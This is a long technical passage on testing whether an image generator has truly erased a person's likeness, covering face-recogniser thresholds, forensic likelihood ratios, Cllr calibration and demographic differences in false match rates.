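The developer in the worked example could get almost any result by choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. At a threshold of 0.21, 87% of the degraded likenesses match, compared with 11% at 0.50 and 2% at 0.60. The developer could therefore choose 0.60 and report that 98% of the pictures no longer match, but 66% of the target person's own photographs would also fail to match at that threshold. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that pairs above 0.6 in their photographs almost always show the same person, but this doesn't justify the threshold, because pairs below 0.6 can also show the same person.

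A developer can choose a flattering threshold without meaning to deceive anyone. If they try three recognisers and a few plausible thresholds, then keep the combination that best fits their own impression of the pictures, they will tend to choose one that makes the erasure look more successful.

The obvious remedy is to fix the threshold before testing, as Tok did. *From Measurement to Mitigation* sets the threshold on one group of people, keeps it fixed through repeated tests on others, and reports the measured FMR and the number of false matches. Reporting the measured FMR matters because a threshold can perform differently on new people, as *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) found with partly covered faces.

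*From Measurement to Mitigation* uses a separate threshold for each method it tests, which is reasonable because those methods change the embeddings that the recogniser compares. Erasure methods change the generator but not the recogniser, so an erasure study should use the same threshold for every method it tests with a given recogniser.

Other settings can affect the result just as much. A face detector has its own threshold, the minimum confidence score for counting something as a face. Tok first tried the usual value of 0.5, found that the detector missed many faces, and lowered the threshold to 0.1 for the evaluation. This was sensible, but a developer could raise the threshold so that the detector misses faces in pictures that still show the person. The threshold should therefore also be fixed before the main test, along with the choice of reference photographs.

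A developer could commit months in advance to a threshold, such as 0.60, that hides most of the likenesses. Committing early is useful only if the developer also explains the choice, for example by reporting how many control people and how many real photographs of the target person match at that threshold.

### Whether one threshold suits everyone

An FMR of 1% is an average over many people, and some faces match strangers more often than others. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes a traditional biometric classification that uses animal names. Sheep are easy to recognise, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves are good at imitating others. An erasure would tend to look more successful than it is for a goat, because real likenesses often fail to match, and less successful than it is for a lamb, because strangers often match by chance.

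Suppose that strangers score 0.12 on average against a woman with a common type of face, with a standard deviation of 0.08. At the shared threshold of 0.21, about 12% of them match her. Even after a perfect erasure, the generator's images would still match her at about that rate, and the developer would seem to have failed to erase her. For a woman with a more distinctive face, strangers might average 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and only about one in 100,000 would match. Razeghi's definition of distinguishable faces guards against this variation by limiting the false match rate for every pair of people, instead of the average rate.

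A tester could give each woman her own threshold, set so that 1% of strangers match her. The thresholds would be about 0.31 for the common face and 0.12 for the distinctive one. But if both generators still produced the degraded likenesses from the worked example, 64% of the likenesses of the woman with the common face would match her, compared with 97% for the other woman. Separate thresholds equalize the rate of false matches, but the test would still miss more likenesses of the woman with the common face.

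Another option is to adjust the scores and keep one threshold. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) discusses a method called S-norm, which measures how unusual a score is for each of the two faces. In its common form, the adjusted score is

s′ = ½ [(s − μ₁)/σ₁ + (s − μ₂)/σ₂]

Here s is the original score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each face's scores against a group of strangers. In the target person's half of the formula, a score of 0.25 is 1.6 standard deviations above average for the common face and 5 above for the distinctive one. The other half adjusts for the generated picture, which helps if the picture's style produces unusually low scores against everybody.

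*Identities, Not Pairs* also proves that a tester can limit the FMR of such adjusted scores without assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The proof requires the calibration faces and the test faces to be statistically interchangeable. Photographs of strangers and pictures from an altered generator probably aren't, which is another reason to calibrate on generated pictures of control people.

*The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) argues that classes such as "lamb" and "goat" are fuzzy and depend on how a system is calibrated, so a tester should not treat them as permanent traits. Someone who often matches strangers in ArcFace may not do so in AdaFace, so the tester has to measure this again for each recogniser. Setting a personal threshold also takes many control people, because even with 500 independent strangers, the threshold for a 1% FMR depends on the five highest scores.

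For most erasure studies, it is probably simpler to keep one threshold and report each person's own background rate beside their result. If 14% of the altered generator's pictures match the woman with the common face, and 12% of the control people's pictures do, there is little sign that the generator still draws her. The same 14% would be strong evidence of failure for the woman with the distinctive face. Setting a threshold for each demographic group is a coarser way to adjust for background rates, while a likelihood ratio can weigh each score without a threshold.

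## How forensic science weighs and validates a face comparison

At a threshold of 0.21, a generated face that scores 0.20 against the target person is not a match, while faces that score 0.22 and 0.45 both are. But scores of 0.20 and 0.22 are almost equally strong evidence, and 0.45 is much stronger than either. Forensic scientists who compare faces for courts have the same problem. Many of them now report how strongly a comparison supports one explanation over another, instead of declaring a match.

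*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) describes how, over more than thirty years of casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a verbal opinion stopped being enough. Courts and defence lawyers now want to know how strong the evidence is and how well the laboratory has tested its method. The whole institute has worked this way since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). ENFSI (2015), a network of about 60 European forensic laboratories, recommends the same approach for every kind of forensic evidence. It notes that an examiner who declares an identification outright goes beyond what the comparison alone can show.

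### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable a finding is under two competing statements, which forensic scientists call propositions:

LR = P(finding | proposition 1) / P(finding | proposition 2)

For a generated portrait, proposition 1 might be that it shows the target person, and proposition 2 that it shows a stranger. The finding is the similarity score. An LR above 1 supports proposition 1, an LR below 1 supports proposition 2, and an LR of 1 supports neither.

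In the invented example used to compare thresholds, strangers score 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.07, and degraded likenesses of the target person score 0.35 on average with a standard deviation of 0.12. The likelihood ratio (LR) for a score is the height of the likeness curve at that score divided by the height of the stranger curve. At a score of 0.25, the heights are 2.35 and 0.096, respectively, so the LR is about 24.

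| Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.21 | LR |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.05 | No match | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | No match | 2.7 |
| 0.22 | Match | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | Match | 24 |
| 0.45 | Match | about 5 million |

A score of 0.20 counts as "no match" even though it is 2.7 times more probable if the picture shows the target person.

The verdict also has an LR. At this threshold, 13% of the degraded likenesses and 99% of the strangers fail to match, so "no match" has an LR of about 0.13, which is fair evidence that the picture shows a stranger. At the strictest threshold in the earlier example, with a false match rate of one in a million, 61% of the likenesses and practically all strangers fail to match, so the LR is 0.61, which is very weak evidence. If a paper reports only the verdict, readers can't tell whether "no match" is fair evidence or very weak evidence.

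### What the ratio does not mean

An LR of 24 does not mean that the picture is 24 times more likely to show the target person than a stranger. That also depends on how likely she was to appear before anyone looked at the score. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × LR

Suppose an altered generator still draws her in one picture out of 1,000. The odds that a given picture shows her start at 1 to 999. A score of 0.25 raises them to about 24 to 999, or a probability of 2.4%. If the generator still draws her in half its pictures, the same score raises the probability to 96%.

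Forensic scientists use the term "transposing the conditional" for confusing the probability of the findings if a proposition is true with the probability that the proposition is true given the findings. A cow is very likely to have four legs, but that does not make a four-legged animal very likely to be a cow. ENFSI tells its laboratories to report only how probable the findings are under each proposition. The judge or jury uses the rest of the case to set the odds of the propositions before taking the comparison into account.

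In an erasure test, those starting odds depend on how often the generator still draws the target person, which is what the tester is trying to find out. A tester who turns a single LR into a probability has therefore already assumed how often that happens.

The opposite mistake is to ignore an LR because it is close to 1. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) points out that several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent and all support the same conclusion. The same could be true of many slightly suspicious pictures from one generator.

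### The choice of comparison data

The LR of 24 rests on the assumption that a surviving likeness would be degraded. If the tester instead expects it to be as good as a photograph, with an average score of 0.55, the LR for a score of 0.25 falls to about 1.5, because a score that low is then unlikely under either proposition. On ENFSI's verbal scale, an LR of 24 is "moderate support", while 1.5 is below the range for even "weak support".

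For a score of 0.20, the conclusion depends on the quality of likeness the tester expects. The likelihood ratio is 2.7 to 1 in favour of the target person if the tester expects degraded likenesses, but 12 to 1 in favour of a stranger if the tester expects good ones. A developer who calibrates on photographs, as many would by default, could in good faith report weakened but recognisable likenesses as evidence of successful erasure.

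Proposition 2 matters just as much. Suppose the developer redirected the target person to a replacement whose pictures score against her with a mean of 0.29, the average for Tok's least similar replacements, and a standard deviation of 0.07. If proposition 2 is that the picture shows the replacement, a score of 0.25 has an LR of about 0.5 instead of 24.

Geradts found a related problem with artificial look-alikes. Face recognisers gave 74% to 84% of the look-alike pairs an LR above 1, and 7% to 9% an LR above 100. Those LRs were calibrated against strangers of the same ancestry and gender, so a high value is evidence against a random stranger but not against somebody who looks very similar. As ENFSI notes, both propositions can be false, and the LR has no bearing on a third possibility that nobody considered.

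Morrison and colleagues use the term "relevant population" for the people who might be the source if the suspect is not. For an erased actress in her thirties, these are the faces a generator would draw from the same prompt if it had never learned hers, probably mostly women of about her age. A tester who used a mix of men, women and children instead would get too low an average similarity between her face and strangers' faces, and so would overstate the evidence that the generator can still draw her.

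### Calibration and its limits

Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, and nobody knows the true curves anyway. Calibration is the step that turns scores into LRs using pairs whose answers the tester already knows. Geradts and many others use logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds that a pair shows the same person) = a + b × score

These odds partly reflect the mix of pairs in the calibration data. If the data contain ten different-person pairs for every same-person pair, the odds start at 1 to 10, and the software has to divide by 1/10 to get the LR. If the result is ln LR = −6 + 36 × score, a score of 0.25 gives an LR of about 20 (ln LR = 3), and a score of 0.10 gives an LR of about 0.09.

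Likelihood ratios (LRs) are well calibrated if each value equals its rate among same-person pairs divided by its rate among different-person pairs. An LR of 10, for example, should occur at ten times the rate among same-person pairs. If it occurs at only twice the rate, the system overstates the strength of the evidence.

Very large and very small LRs need particular care. The LR of 5 million for a score of 0.45 comes from the far tail of a bell curve. A tester who has compared 500 strangers with the target person has almost certainly never seen a score that high, so those data can't distinguish an LR of 5 million from one of a few thousand. Geradts therefore limits LRs with ELUB, a method that sets empirical lower and upper bounds. Morrison and colleagues recommend a simpler check. If a system produced LRs between 1/1,000 and 100 during testing and then gives 10,000 in a real case, somebody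 has probably made a mistake.

The lower bound matters more for an erasure claim. A developer who wants to report an LR of 1/1,000 needs evidence that a surviving likeness would almost never score that low. That evidence requires a large collection of known likenesses, including poor ones, which few erasure studies have.

### Cllr

The usual measure of a system's LRs is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. The tester runs the system on pairs with known answers and calculates

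Cllr = ½ × [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

The first sum covers the N₁ same-person pairs and the second the N₂ different-person pairs. A same-person pair adds 0.014 to the first sum if its LR is 100, 1 if its LR is 1, and 6.7 if its LR is a badly misleading 1/100. A perfect system would have a Cllr of 0, while one that always gave an LR of 1, which provides no information, would have a Cllr of 1.

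Cllr can be high for two reasons. The system may fail to separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, or it may separate them well but give LRs that are too large or too small. To tell which, the tester recalibrates the LRs as well as possible using the known answers and calculates Cllr again. The new value measures poor separation, and the difference between the two values measures poor calibration. Free software from the Netherlands Forensic Institute computes both, as its *Assessing LR system performance* explains.

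*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications and found no clear answer to whether a Cllr of, say, 0.3 is good. The values for face comparison ranged from 0.12 to 1.662, and the system with the worst value would have scored better if it had reported a likelihood ratio of 1 every time. Much of the variation came from the data. In Geradts's tests on artificial faces, the same eight recognisers scored between 0.115 and 0.204 on simulated stills from security cameras, but between 0.347 and 0.500 on simulated video.

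Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logical cutoff is 1, because any well-calibrated system below it provides some information. That cutoff makes sense in court, where a weak LR does little harm and other evidence may add to it, but it is too lenient for testing erasure. A poor recogniser would give almost every picture an LR near 1, and a developer could present this as finding no evidence of the target person. To support an erasure claim, the LRs have to be well below 1, and only a system that separates likenesses from strangers fairly well can produce such values.

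Cllr gives equal weight to missed likenesses and false alarms, although misses are the more serious error in an erasure test. An overall Cllr can also hide differences in calibration between demographic groups.

### What validation demands

Before a laboratory uses an LR system in a case, it should show that the system works on that kind of case. Morrison and colleagues wrote their consensus for voice comparison, but nearly all of it applies to faces. The test pairs should have the same problems as the evidence. If the case compares a blurred still with a passport photograph, each test pair should do the same. For erasure, each pair should combine a picture from an altered generator with a real photograph.

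No person should appear in both the calibration data and the test data. Otherwise the results will look too good, because the system has already been adjusted to fit the people it is tested on. Geradts split the data five ways and never put the same person in both the calibration and test parts. A developer would break this rule by calibrating a recogniser on pictures of Taylor Swift and then reporting how well it detects her.

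The laboratory should also state in advance how good the results must be. Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly (2016) list six properties, including accuracy, calibration and robustness, in a table in *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation*, a companion to their guideline on validating LR methods. Each property has a measure, a criterion (for example, a Cllr below 0.2) and a verdict of pass or fail. Laboratories can choose their own criteria, but should make them public and hard to change once validation has started.

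The fingerprint example from Ramos and colleagues also shows how hard it is to find good test data. They developed the method on simulated marks from 26 people and validated it on 58 real marks from casework. They got 481 same-source comparisons from those 58 marks by taking small clusters of features from each one, so the sample is much less varied than 481 separate marks would be. Nobody had watched the real marks being made, so the correct answers came from human examiners, which the paper calls "ground-truth by proxy".

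Neither the system under test nor the human judges may have access to the answers. Danish examiners use a double-blind procedure with full documentation, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. ENFSI says examiners should write down what they would expect to find under each proposition before the examination, and should not change the propositions to suit the findings. If a developer sets out to show that no text prompt produces the target person, but a nickname does, the developer should report a failure rather than a success at blocking her full name.

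Morrison and colleagues recommend that a laboratory stop if validation shows that the system is badly calibrated, or if no suitable test data exist. The equivalent for an erasure study would be to report that the recogniser's results could not show whether the person had been erased, which published studies very rarely do.

### Examiners and algorithms

Separate guidance covers comparisons by eye. The Danish examiners use guidelines from FISWG, a working group on facial identification, for their feature-by-feature analysis. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison Overview and Methodology Guidelines* (2022), a US document that shares its title with one of FISWG's, defines facial comparison as a manual process. ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Comparison* explicitly excludes recognition algorithms. ENFSI has a 2018 best practice manual for facial image comparison. ISO 21043, an international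 standard for forensic science in general, has separate parts on interpreting and reporting findings.

An examiner can assign an LR without software. In one of ENFSI's worked examples, an examiner compares a dim security camera still from an arson case with photographs of a suspect. The examiner puts the probability of the observed similarities at about 0.999 if the still shows the suspect and below 0.01 if it shows another man, which gives an LR of more than 100. Both figures rest on the examiner's knowledge and experience, so a court would want to know how often that examiner is right on comparisons where the answer is known.

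Phillips and colleagues tested human and machine accuracy together in 2018. OSAC cites their finding that super-recognisers did as well as trained examiners. Geradts cites the same study for the claim that software already beats most examiners on good images.

Recognisers have improved since, but poor images remain difficult. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the commercial forensic system in Geradts's 2026 tests missed 17.1% of same-person pairs on simulated camera stills and 44.0% on simulated video. Geradts adds that when software fails on an image, the examiner often has to compare the faces by eye. Erasure tests also need human judgement most for the distorted pictures that recognisers handle poorly.

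### A generated face has no source

A photograph shows Emma Stone if she was in front of the camera, even if it barely looks like her. But if an altered generator draws a woman with Stone's eyes and a different jaw, there is no underlying fact about who the woman is. Face comparison in court depends on the proposition that two pictures have the same source, so that proposition needs a new meaning for generated portraits.

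Forensic scientists already use "source" for more than people. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, gives the examples of a bullet that comes from a gun and a glass fragment that comes from a window. In this sense, the source of a generated picture is the generator. A tester could use these propositions:

1. A generator that still depicts the target person produced this picture.
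2. A generator that never learned to depict her produced it, from the same input.

One advantage is that the tester can make examples with known answers. The unaltered generator provides examples for proposition 1. For proposition 2, most testers would have to use control people, because few can afford to retrain a generator.

These propositions also work for uploaded photographs. A face copied from an uploaded photograph of Jess Asato may score 0.70. If the propositions were simply that the picture shows Asato or a stranger, the LR would be very large. Under the new propositions it is close to 1, because a generator that never learned her face could copy it just as well. ENFSI makes a similar distinction between evidence that John Brown's shoe left a footprint at a crime scene and evidence that Brown was wearing it.

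Pictures without a face need no special rule either, because ENFSI counts the absence of a result as a finding. If the altered generator produces an empty room, the LR depends on how often each kind of generator would produce one. If both would do so equally often, the LR is 1 and the empty room should not count as evidence of erasure.

The main difficulty is that "still depicts" can mean many things. After a failed erasure, a generator might draw the target person every time or once in 100 pictures. If it draws her in a share p of its pictures and strangers in the rest, the LR for one picture is

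p × (LR if every picture shows her) + (1 − p)

With the degraded likenesses from the earlier example, this gives:

| Share of pictures that show her if the erasure failed | LR for a score of 0.25 | LR for a score of 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 24 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.99 |

One picture of an obvious stranger is strong evidence that the erasure worked if a failed erasure would make her appear every time, but almost no evidence if it would make her appear in only 1% of pictures. The developer therefore has to say how small a failure the test should detect. An LR for the whole generator also depends on how many pictures the tester makes.

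The tester also needs examples of degraded likenesses, which the unaltered generator doesn't provide. The tester could make some by erasing other people from the generator and stopping each erasure partway, then ask human raters which of the resulting faces are still recognisable. The raters' answers would serve as a proxy for ground truth, as in the fingerprint study.

A calibration made on generated faces may not carry over well to other material. Geradts built one from artificial camera stills and applied it to real surveillance images of 130 people. The Cllr was 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 from a calibration on the real images themselves. But Geradts had first adjusted each score for how similar the face was to 600 artificial strangers. Without that adjustment the Cllr was 0.13, and a slightly different adjustment gave 4% to 7% of the different-person pairs an LR above 1. Geradts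 chose the successful combination after trying several, and says it needs confirmation on other images. The experiment also did not compare generated faces with photographs, as an erasure test does.

For someone like Asato, a third pair of propositions may be more useful: that people who know her would recognise her in the picture, or that they would not. Human viewers can supply the known answers directly.

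### Objections to likelihood ratios

Many people find LRs hard to understand. The laboratory behind ENFSI's arson example avoids the term, partly because its language has no suitable word for "likelihood", and instead reports a level on a numbered scale. Danish examiners also use a scale, from −3 to +3. Verbal scales are easier to read but have some of the same problems as thresholds, since LRs of 999 and 1,001 get different labels on ENFSI's scale. ENFSI calls that difference trivial and asks laboratories to indicate the LR's order of magnitude as well. Developers and regulators have more time than a jury to study a number, so an erasure report can reasonably give the LR and state the two propositions in words.

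Forensic scientists also disagree about what an LR is. ENFSI lets examiners base an LR on their own experience if they can justify it. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects such personal probabilities and treats the LR as an estimate of a true but unknown value, to be reported with its margin of error. The second view is easier to follow in erasure testing than in most criminal cases, because a generator can produce thousands of comparison pictures cheaply. Anyone who reports an LR of 24 could repeat the calculation with different control people and show how much the LR varies.

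Some practitioners object to validation requirements. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) argues that there is more than one acceptable way to show that a method works, and defends competency tests for human experts who compare voices by ear. This is reasonable for erasure too, because a panel of viewers who reliably spot the target person in pictures with known answers may judge better than a recogniser with a good Cllr on photographs.

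Vergeer discusses a more technical criticism, that a similarity score leaves out how common a face is. In the threshold example, strangers score an average of 0.12 against the woman with the common face (standard deviation 0.08) and 0.00 against the woman with the distinctive face (standard deviation 0.05). If the degraded likenesses of both women average 0.35, a score of 0.25 has an LR of about 1.8 for the first woman and 79,000 for the second. A single calibration for everyone would give both women an LR of 24.

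Vergeer accepts that such systems are less informative than those that model the features directly, but shows that, if well calibrated, they are still better on average than having no LR. This supports using them across many cases, but for the woman with the common face, the LR of 24 would greatly exaggerate the evidence that the generator still draws her. The tester can calibrate on comparisons between strangers and her own photographs, which forensic scientists call anchoring. The other woman's LR of 79,000 would still need a cap, because no realistic number of control people could support a value that high.

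This work may be unnecessary for a study that only ranks erasure methods, because match rates for the target person and control people are probably enough. The LR is most useful for a claim about one person when many scores fall between about 0.15 and 0.35, the range where the verdict depends most on the threshold.

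## Differences between demographic groups

A threshold that matches 1% of strangers on average may match several per cent of them in one ethnic group and almost none in another. Two equally successful erasures could then get different results because the targets belong to different groups. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such a gap a "demographic differential" in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), and considers the term more precise than "bias".

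In *ISO/IEC 19795-10*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) defines a separate differential for each kind of error. If the false match rate is 1% in group A and 3% in group B, the false positive differential is two percentage points, or a factor of three. If the false non-match rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, the false negative differential is ten percentage points, or a factor of two.

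A high false match rate (FMR) in the target person's group makes the erasure look less effective than it is, and a high false non-match rate (FNMR) makes it look more effective. A tester who knows only that the face recognition software is "less accurate" for a group can't tell which way the result will be wrong.

### NIST's measurements

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and rarest among Eastern Europeans, but a number of algorithms developed in China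 had low false match rates for East Asian faces. False matches were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults.

The groups that the software missed most often differed between sets of photographs. In police mugshots, taken under standard conditions, misses were most common among Asian and American Indian people. In poorer pictures from border crossings, they were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. One possible cause, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, is lighting that under-exposes dark skin. A generator that draws dark-skinned people in too little light might cause misses in the same way. False matches, by contrast, occur even in excellent pictures, for example because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

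NIST has continued these tests, and the gaps remain large for some algorithms. Its slides from December 2025 include an Innovatrics algorithm with a threshold meant to give an FMR of 3 in 100,000. About one comparison in 72 gave a false match among Nigerian women over 65, versus about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35.

The size of the gap between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST also estimated false match rates from searches of a large photograph database. With one algorithm, the rate for West African women was about 60 times the rate for Eastern European women, while with another it was about four times the rate. NIST reports that some developers have worked on the problem since 2019, although the leading algorithms still generally make more errors for some groups than for others.

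Grother and colleagues also warn that many academic studies hide the gap by adjusting the threshold for each group until the FMR reaches a chosen value, then reporting only the FNMR. Most real systems use one threshold for everyone, so readers need both error rates for each group at that threshold.

### What the ISO standard asks for

Under *ISO/IEC 19795-10*, evaluators first write a test plan that names the groups, explains how they will assign people to each one, and justifies the sample size. Their final report must cover the experimental design, intended application, people tested, differences between groups, and policy for setting thresholds. The standard also addresses statistical uncertainty, which matters when a group contains only a few people.

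NIST uses two summary measures that the standard requires. The first divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The second is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every group has the same rate. ISO leaves it to regulators and buyers to set acceptable limits for both. A project to revise the standard began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a page from the German standards body DIN.

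ISO advises evaluators not to infer someone's ethnicity or gender from the face picture they are testing. For example, a lens that makes a face look wider could affect both the label and the similarity score. This advice is hard to follow for generated faces, since there is nobody to ask. An erasure test can largely avoid the problem by using how the target person describes herself.

### Geradts's study

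NIST mostly tests commercial products, while erasure studies tend to use open recognisers such as ArcFace and AdaFace. In November 2026, Geradts tested eight recognisers: versions of ArcFace and AdaFace, another open recogniser, and a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. The study also used generated faces, which brings it closer to an erasure test.

Geradts defined 18 ancestry groups, crossed them with gender and five age bands, and used image generators to make a passport photograph for each description. A vision-language model rejected photographs that did not fit. Geradts then removed people whose faces were too similar to another person's, which left 4,991 synthetic people.

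An image editor placed each person in 13 everyday scenes, such as a street or a shop. Geradts kept a clean copy of each scene and made two degraded copies that imitate security-camera stills, with faces about 64 and 32 pixels wide. The test also included simulated videos from six types of camera. The recognisers compared 689,484 pairs, and the two people in a different-person pair always shared ancestry and gender. For each type of picture, Geradts set one threshold that gave an FMR of 0.1% across everyone combined.

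False match rates hardly differed between groups on passport photographs. On degraded stills and video, the software made false matches two to three times as often as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces, but almost never for European ones. The estimates for single groups are rough. For example, the commercial system's false match rate for Indonesian faces on video was 2.5 times the average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.7.

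Poor image quality doesn't explain the gap between groups. When Geradts adjusted for quality, gender, age and features such as glasses, the effect of ancestry on different-person scores fell only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. The gap also appeared in the clean scenes, which are the most similar to ordinary generated pictures: the commercial system's FMR for Afro-Caribbean faces was 3.7 times the average, although the interval ran from 1.2 to 6.8.

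The passport result seems to conflict with NIST's, since NIST found large gaps between groups even on good portraits. One reason may be that Geradts removed people whose passport photographs were very similar when building the collection. This also removed the pairs most likely to cause false matches, and it removed far more people from some groups than from others. Good pictures may therefore not eliminate the gaps.

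Geradts also measured the effect on likelihood ratios (LRs). When all 18 groups shared one calibration, LRs were about 2.1 times too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European faces, relative to the average group, a gap of more than fivefold. A recent version of AdaFace was the most accurate recogniser on scenes and stills but had the largest gap on video, about 6.5-fold, so a more accurate recogniser is not necessarily fairer.

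A second recogniser may not reveal the problem either. Mostly the same groups had the most false matches across the recognisers, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 on video. Tok's check with AdaFace was good evidence that the erasure result was not specific to ArcFace, but it would not detect a bias that both recognisers share.

### Checks on real faces

Differences measured on generated faces may come from the generator rather than the recogniser, so Geradts repeated the comparisons on photographs. The table gives averages over six open recognisers for two collections of celebrity pictures, BFW and RFW. The FMR is scaled so that 1 is the average for each collection. An LR factor above 1 means the shared calibration overstated the evidence that two pictures showed the same person.

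| Group | FMR, BFW | LR factor, BFW | FMR, RFW | LR factor, RFW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Indian | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.26 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

White faces had by far the lowest FMR in both collections. The order of the other groups differed between the collections, and Asian faces had overstated LRs in BFW but understated ones in RFW. The table is therefore better evidence for a general claim about white faces than for a ranking of the other groups.

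Likelihood ratios differed much less between groups in RFW. Its pictures are better, and its same-person and different-person scores are so far apart that a shift in scores between groups has little effect. On a third collection, FairFace, the commercial system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for the worst group as for the best, and 2.5 times as high for women as for men.

A single summary figure can make gaps between groups look smaller. In BFW, the false match rate for Indian faces is ten times the rate for white faces, but only about 2.3 times the geometric mean of the four groups' rates. A reader who saw only the second ratio might not realise how low the rate for white faces was.

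### What this implies for erasure

Geradts did not study erasure or compare generated faces with photographs, so the consequences for an erasure test are inference.

Suppose a developer perfectly erases an Indian woman and a white woman, and the generator now draws strangers from the same demographic group in place of each. At the average FMR of 0.1% and with the BFW ratios, 10,000 pictures for each woman would produce about 17 chance matches for the Indian woman and two for the white woman. The Indian woman's erasure would look worse, although both worked equally well.

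That difference is negligible if a study reports a match rate of 4%, but it matters more if a single match means the erasure failed. Suppose the average false match rate is 1%, the ratios between groups stay the same, and the test uses 24 independent pictures. A perfect erasure would then fail for about a third of Indian women but only 4% of white women.

Likelihood ratios (LRs) lead to a similar problem. Suppose a picture still resembles the target person, and a calibration for her own group would give it an LR of 10. Geradts's shared calibration would give it about 21 if she were Indonesian and 3.9 if she were Northern European. It would understate the evidence that the generator still draws the European woman, so her erasure would look more successful than it is.

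A difference in FNMR could strengthen, cancel or reverse these effects. The next table uses invented error rates and 1,000 pictures per person.

| Target person's group | FMR | FNMR | Matches after a perfect erasure | Matches if one picture in ten still shows her |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 0.2% | 10% | 2 | 92 |
| Group B, same FNMR | 2.4% | 10% | 24 | 112 |
| Group B, lower FNMR | 2.4% | 5% | 24 | 117 |
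| Group B, higher FNMR | 2.4% | 30% | 24 | 92 |

The false non-match rate (FNMR) doesn't affect the number of matches after a perfect erasure, because there are no likenesses to miss. But if the erasure partly fails, a higher FNMR in group B can offset that group's higher false match rate (FMR). Both women then get 92 matches, although the software has missed 30 likenesses of the woman from group B and only 10 of the other woman.

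The lower-FNMR row is also plausible, because if all of a group's scores are higher, more strangers match but fewer likenesses fail to match. However, the border photographs in NIST's 2019 study suggest that some African and Caribbean people have both more false matches and more false non-matches. A tester therefore can't work out a group's FNMR from its FMR.

Erasure will also look more successful for one group if the face detector misses more faces in that group and the tester counts those pictures as successes. The commercial system in Geradts's study failed to find a face in 22% of the pictures at its default setting and in 3.3% after Geradts changed the setting. Geradts recommends reporting detection failures for each group.

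### How alike a generator draws people

The generator also contributes to these differences. When Geradts used the generator Z-Image-Turbo, he had to discard 70% of the West African candidates because they were near-duplicates of somebody else, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Groups with more similar faces also tended to have higher false match rates.

ArcFace was used to identify near-duplicate faces, so part of the gap may reflect its difficulty in telling West African faces apart. Real photographs of the same groups provide a check, because ArcFace would have the same difficulty with them. The generated faces were more similar to one another than the photographed faces were, and this excess similarity was about twice as large for non-white faces as for white faces.

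The size of this effect depends on the generator. Geradts gave the same 1,008 descriptions to Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2 [klein]. Different people looked more alike in FLUX.2's images, with an average similarity of 0.33 compared with 0.15 for Qwen, but the LR gap between groups was about half as large on a logarithmic scale.

A generic replacement face may resemble the target person more in some demographic groups than in others. If a generator can draw only a narrow range of West African women's faces, the stranger it draws in place of a West African actress may look quite like her. Face-recognition software and people who know her might then find a likeness, even if the generator had retained nothing specific to her.

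Choosing the replacement person by similarity score doesn't fully solve the problem of differences between demographic groups. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues pick at random from the people who score within 0.01 of 0.2 against the target person. Someone with that score might be a fairly ordinary stranger in a group whose scores are generally high, but look unusually similar to the target in another group.

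The face that replaces an erased person's may also belong to a different demographic group. In the MACE benchmark's larger tests, Lu and colleagues steer each erased name towards "a person". Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, studied what eight newer generators draw when a prompt asks only for a person. Most drew too many white faces, and young Black women made up only 1.3% of the results on average, about a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce.

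If MACE followed that pattern, it might often replace Rihanna with a white stranger. NIST's searches show that false matches are much rarer between people from distant parts of the world than within one group. Rihanna's erasure would then produce very few chance matches, even though some recognisers have a high false match rate for Black women. A test that compares her with Black controls would overestimate how many chance matches to expect.

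### Who is on the celebrity lists

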